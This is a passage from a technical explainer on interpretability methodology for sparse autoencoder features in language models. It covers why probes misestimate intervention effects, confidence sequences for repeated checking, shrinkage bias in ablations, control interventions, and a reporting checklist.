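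The range of interventions matters as much as the range of prompts. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a version that kept half the units in one layer. Each test swapped some of the units' activations between two images and checked whether the two networks still agreed. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, they agreed in 99% of tests, but at 50% they agreed in only 69%. The two figures measure agreement under different interventions, so neither is the "true" agreement.

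In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) recommend keeping the reconstruction error. They add that the edited activation may still not resemble one the model would produce naturally.

### Why activations do not determine the effect

The proof by Guo, Li and Chen that observed activations generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention concerns the first-order effect, which they call the attribution:

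$$\text{attribution} = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each direction. If the response is linear, the attribution equals the actual effect.

A small example shows why the proof holds. Suppose every prompt gives an activation with two equal coordinates, $(X, X)$, and an output of $X$. The model could be using only the second coordinate, only the first, or three times the first minus twice the second. Raising the first coordinate by 1 while leaving the second alone would change the output by 0, 1 or 3, respectively. Even with perfect measurements of both coordinates, no correlation, regression or significance test on the observed activations can distinguish these models, because they all produce the same data.

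In the experiments by Guo, Li and Chen, more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which the observed activations differed. The figure is this high partly because they compared prompts only within groups that shared an answer and length. No group had more than 11 prompts, so the differences covered at most ten dimensions out of thousands. Unlimited prompts whose activations varied in every direction could in principle reveal the sensitivities, but researchers who have the model can compute the gradient with one backward pass per prompt or run the intervention.

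### Three reasons a probe gives the wrong effect

A common way to turn an association into a predicted effect is to fit a linear probe, a regression of the output on a feature's strength, and multiply its slope by the average size of the edit. Guo, Li and Chen show that the error of this prediction splits exactly into three terms:

$$\text{probe's prediction} - \text{attribution} = \text{curvature} + \text{omitted variables} - \text{covariance}$$

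They call the curvature term the Stein residual. Each of their simplest examples isolates one term. The column of actual effects, which follows from the same formulas, shows what the full intervention would do:

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual effect | Source of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x = -1$ or $1$ | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Curvature |
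| $(X, X)$ | Second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 | Omitted variables |
| $x = 0$ or $2$ | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | Covariance |

In the top row, the probe fits a straight line with a slope of 1 through outputs of −1 and 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. In the middle row, the probe reads the first coordinate, and its estimate of that coordinate's effect includes the effect of the second, which always moves with it.

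The bottom row is an ablation, so the size of the edit varies with the activation. The probe's slope of 0.5 times the average edit of −1 gives a predicted effect of −0.5. This matches the actual effect, even though the calculation leaves out the fact that the edit is −2 where the model is most sensitive and zero where it is not sensitive at all. The attribution is twice the actual effect because the gradient describes only the starting point, and the model becomes less sensitive as $x$ falls. A gradient therefore can't replace running a large intervention.

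### Tests on four models

Guo, Li and Chen tested the theory on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one autoencoder at one layer of each model. The tasks included naming capital cities, finding antonyms and adding numbers. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. They selected features with a statistical test of importance and fitted a probe to the strength of each feature's direction at the final token.

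The median attribution was only 2.8% to 4.6% of the probe's coefficient, depending on the model. Noisy coefficients could also have produced low ratios, but all 20,000 simulations in which the attribution and the coefficient were truly equal gave a higher median than the real data. The typical simulated median was between 6.7% and 22.6%. The evidence about individual features is weaker, since the gap was statistically significant in only 227 of 756 cases.

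Debiasing the encoder's activations would not close this gap, because the probe instead used the projection of the activation vector onto the feature's direction. An L1 penalty does not shrink that projection.

Gradients predicted the sign of an ablation's effect correctly in at least 91% of cases, and the probe did so in 17% to 35%. The probe did worse than guessing because Guo, Li and Chen counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive at the final token. When they fitted probes to averages over all the prompt's tokens, at most 2% of features still got a prediction of zero. But these probes were still unreliable, giving the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases.

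The gradient's success does not show that the ablations were complete, because Guo, Li and Chen use the encoder's computed activation both to ablate the feature and to predict the effect. If that activation were too low, the predicted and measured effects would both be too small and could still agree perfectly. L1 shrinkage is not a concern for the two Gemma models, because their autoencoders came from Gemma Scope.

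Large doses are a more serious problem for gradients. When the researchers steered by a feature's maximum activation, the response per unit differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half in 4% to 24% of cases. At five times the maximum, this happened in 65% to 74%. The gradient correctly identified the feature with the strongest response in all 28 combinations of model and task at a small dose, in 16 at the maximum activation, and in 5 at five times the maximum, compared with about 3 for random choice. Gradients are therefore useful for finding candidates, but a claim about clamping a feature at several times its maximum needs an experiment at that dose.

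### From an effect to a mechanism

Even a well-measured intervention may not show how the model works without it. Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, and a simple case illustrates it. One coordinate is 1 when a concept is present and 0 otherwise, but does not affect the output. A second coordinate affects the output, but is always 0 on ordinary prompts. The direction halfway between them correlates perfectly with the concept. Patching along that direction from a prompt with the concept into one without it raises both coordinates from 0 to 0.5. The output changes, but only through the second coordinate, which the model never uses on ordinary prompts.

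Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers should state what has to be true for an experiment to support a claim about a mechanism. For sparse autoencoders, they list four assumptions:

- The autoencoder has found the directions that the model itself uses.
- Its features do not divide into simpler ones.
- Each feature stands for one concept.
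- No feature that affects the behaviour is missing.

Experiments by Leask and colleagues cast doubt on these assumptions. About a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data.

Lin and Liu found no section devoted to such assumptions in any of ten interpretability papers. They report the same result for a sample of 30, but the people who classified those papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not check the main texts for such a section.

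The effect of adding a specified vector to the activations does not depend on any of the four assumptions. A researcher who has measured only this effect can report it and leave open whether the model has a single feature for the concept.

### Intervals that remain valid under repeated checking

Researchers often check results while an experiment is running and stop once the results seem clear. Ordinary confidence intervals do not allow for this. If a feature has no effect and a researcher checks a 95% interval at ten evenly spaced points during the experiment, the interval will exclude zero at least once in about 19% of experiments.

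*Certified Interventional Fidelity* replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value with at least 95% probability. The researcher can therefore check the interval after every run and stop at any time. The method requires a score between 0 and 1 and stated distributions of prompts and interventions, and it estimates the average score over those distributions.

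The simpler of Asiaee's two constructions depends only on the number of runs. After $n$ runs, its 95% interval extends

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

on either side of the average. The values of $\delta_n$ add up to 0.05 over all $n$, so the total probability of ever missing the true value is at most 5%. After 2,000 runs the margin is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same type of bound when the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance.

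The other construction gives much narrower intervals when scores vary little. For each possible value of the average, it simulates a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The interval excludes every value for which the gambler's money reaches 20.

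Asiaee tested both on GPT-2 with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Asiaee copied the activations of selected attention heads, components that move information between tokens, from the original sentence into a run on a corrupted version, then measured what share of the model's original preference for the correct name this restored. A set of 13 heads restored 97.2% on average. The betting method needed 102 runs to establish that the true average was at least 90%, while the simpler bound needed 1,875. To establish that it was at least 95%, the betting method needed 357 runs, and 2,000 runs were not enough for the simpler bound.

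A set of only three heads also passed the 90% threshold, after 110 runs. Both results can be correct, but neither shows that its set of heads is the mechanism. Asiaee likewise states that the method does not establish whether the score measures the right thing. If the method were applied to zero-ablation with shrunken activations, it would give a valid interval for the effect of subtracting $f\,d$.

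A confidence sequence can also let a researcher concentrate tests on suspected failures. Suppose the stated distribution applies an intervention equally often at two token positions, where the average scores are 0.2 and 0.6, so the correct overall average is 0.4. If a researcher runs 80% of the tests at the weaker position, the plain average is 0.28. Weighting each score by its intended share divided by its actual share, $0.5/0.8$ at the weaker position and $0.5/0.2$ at the other, restores the average of 0.4. To keep the weights from getting too large, Asiaee always draws a fixed share of the tests from the stated distribution.

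Adaptive sampling lets researchers look closely at suspected failures without distorting the average, but it did not make these experiments faster. On the digit-recognition network, random sampling needed a median of 1,217 runs to confirm one threshold, while two adaptive methods needed 1,708 and 3,800.

Researchers who apply the method to features should also avoid cutting off negative effects. Asiaee's score treats negative values as zero, so if a feature raises an output on half of the prompts and lowers it equally on the other half, the average effect would come out positive instead of zero. Rescaling the full range of effects to run from 0 to 1 prevents this.

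### When more prompts make the answer worse

Suppose that an autoencoder has a relative reconstruction bias $\gamma$ of 0.8, and that the feature under study has shrunk by the same factor, so $f = 0.8a$ on every prompt. Suppose also that the response is linear, and that removing the whole feature would lower the output by 0.375 on average. Zero-ablation then lowers it by only $0.8 \times 0.375 = 0.30$. The measured effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts. The table below gives the 95% intervals when the sample average is exactly 0.30, and its right column shows how often such an interval would contain 0.375 if the researcher repeated the experiment.

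| Prompts | 95% interval | Chance of containing the full effect |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.20 to 0.40 | 68% |
| 2,500 | 0.26 to 0.34 | 4% |
| 10,000 | 0.28 to 0.32 | Practically 0 |

With 400 prompts, the interval is wide enough that it often includes the full effect by chance. Using 10,000 prompts narrows the interval around the shrunken effect instead of the full one.

Correcting for selection does not remove shrinkage bias. If the researcher picked this feature from 200 candidates, a Bonferroni correction widens the margin from 1.96 to 3.66 standard errors. The interval becomes 0.12 to 0.48 with 400 prompts. With 10,000 prompts, it becomes 0.26 to 0.34, which still excludes 0.375.

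If the researcher knew that the feature had kept exactly 80% of its strength, dividing by 0.8 would turn the interval for 10,000 prompts into 0.35 to 0.40. In practice, different refits will give different answers, so a range is more honest. If the refits suggest that the feature kept between 70% and 95% of its strength, an effect of 0.30 corresponds to a full effect between 0.32 and 0.43. Including the sampling error from 10,000 prompts extends this to between 0.30 and 0.46, and the correction for 200 candidates to between 0.28 and 0.48. Most of the uncertainty now comes from the activation, so a better refit would be more useful than more prompts. (Because overlapping features can have activations that are too high, the range may also need to include values above 100%.)

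If the shortfall is constant, the researcher can add the missing effect instead. Suppose the feature's average activation is 1.2 and steering by fixed amounts gives a slope $g$ of 0.25 per unit. The measured effect is $0.25 \times 1.2 = 0.30$. Correcting for a shortfall of 0.3 adds $0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$, so the full effect is 0.375. If the shortfall could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, the full effect is between 0.325 and 0.425.

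It can also be useful to calculate how large a shortfall would change the conclusion. A feature with an effect of 0.33 and no shrinkage would appear more important than this one, but the order would reverse if this feature's shortfall exceeded $0.03/0.25 = 0.12$. Readers can then judge whether a shortfall of that size is plausible. These calculations all assume a linear response. If there is a threshold, the researcher has to run the intervention again.

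### Controls and other autoencoders

A control intervention shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model in general. When Hoang and colleagues ablated sets of features, they also removed 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. Removing five features of the ReLU autoencoder lowered accuracy on sequence copying by 4.3 percentage points, while removing the random sets lowered it by 1.7 points on average. For the TopK autoencoder on labelling sets of words, the drops were 81.6 and 6.4 points. General disturbance therefore accounts for about 40% of the first effect and about 8% of the second.

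For steering, the corresponding control is a random direction of the same length. Lamsiyah and colleagues also recommend testing an edit that should change nothing, which can reveal errors in the intervention code.

Repeating an experiment with another autoencoder tests whether the result depends on one particular set of features. Guo, Li and Chen did this for the gap between probes and attributions, selecting features by the size of the probe's coefficient. On the three models with a suitable second autoencoder, the median attribution was below 1% of that coefficient with both autoencoders. They left out GPT-2 because the available alternative left 73% of the variance unexplained.

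### A reporting list

A claim that clamping a feature made a model talk about bridges should report only the estimand, a control and results on new prompts. A claim that gives the size of an effect, ranks features or concludes that a feature does not matter should report everything on the list. In the table, "Evidence" means that published experiments or proofs show the problem is real. "Inference" means that the recommendation follows from the arithmetic of shrinkage, but nobody appears to have tested how often it would change a published conclusion.

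| What to report | Basis |
|---|---|
| The edit, dose, tokens, prompts and output, and whether the intervention keeps the reconstruction error | Evidence: these choices change the measured effect |
| The training penalty and $\gamma$ | Evidence: L1 training lowered $\gamma$ by very different amounts in two models with the same architecture |
| Raw and refitted magnitudes | Evidence: refits by Gao and colleagues and by Bal revealed shrinkage after L1 training |
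| The effect of the intervention with both magnitudes, and a range for the shortfall | Inference |
| A dose-response curve, including doses below zero | Evidence that small doses do not predict large ones; inference that the curve would reveal incomplete removal |
| Random directions of the same length, or random features of similar strength | Evidence: random edits sometimes had much of the effect |
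| Results on held-out prompts, and the number of features searched | Evidence: the winner's curse |
| Results from more than one autoencoder, including one with another seed | Evidence that features change with the seed; inference that effect sizes change too |
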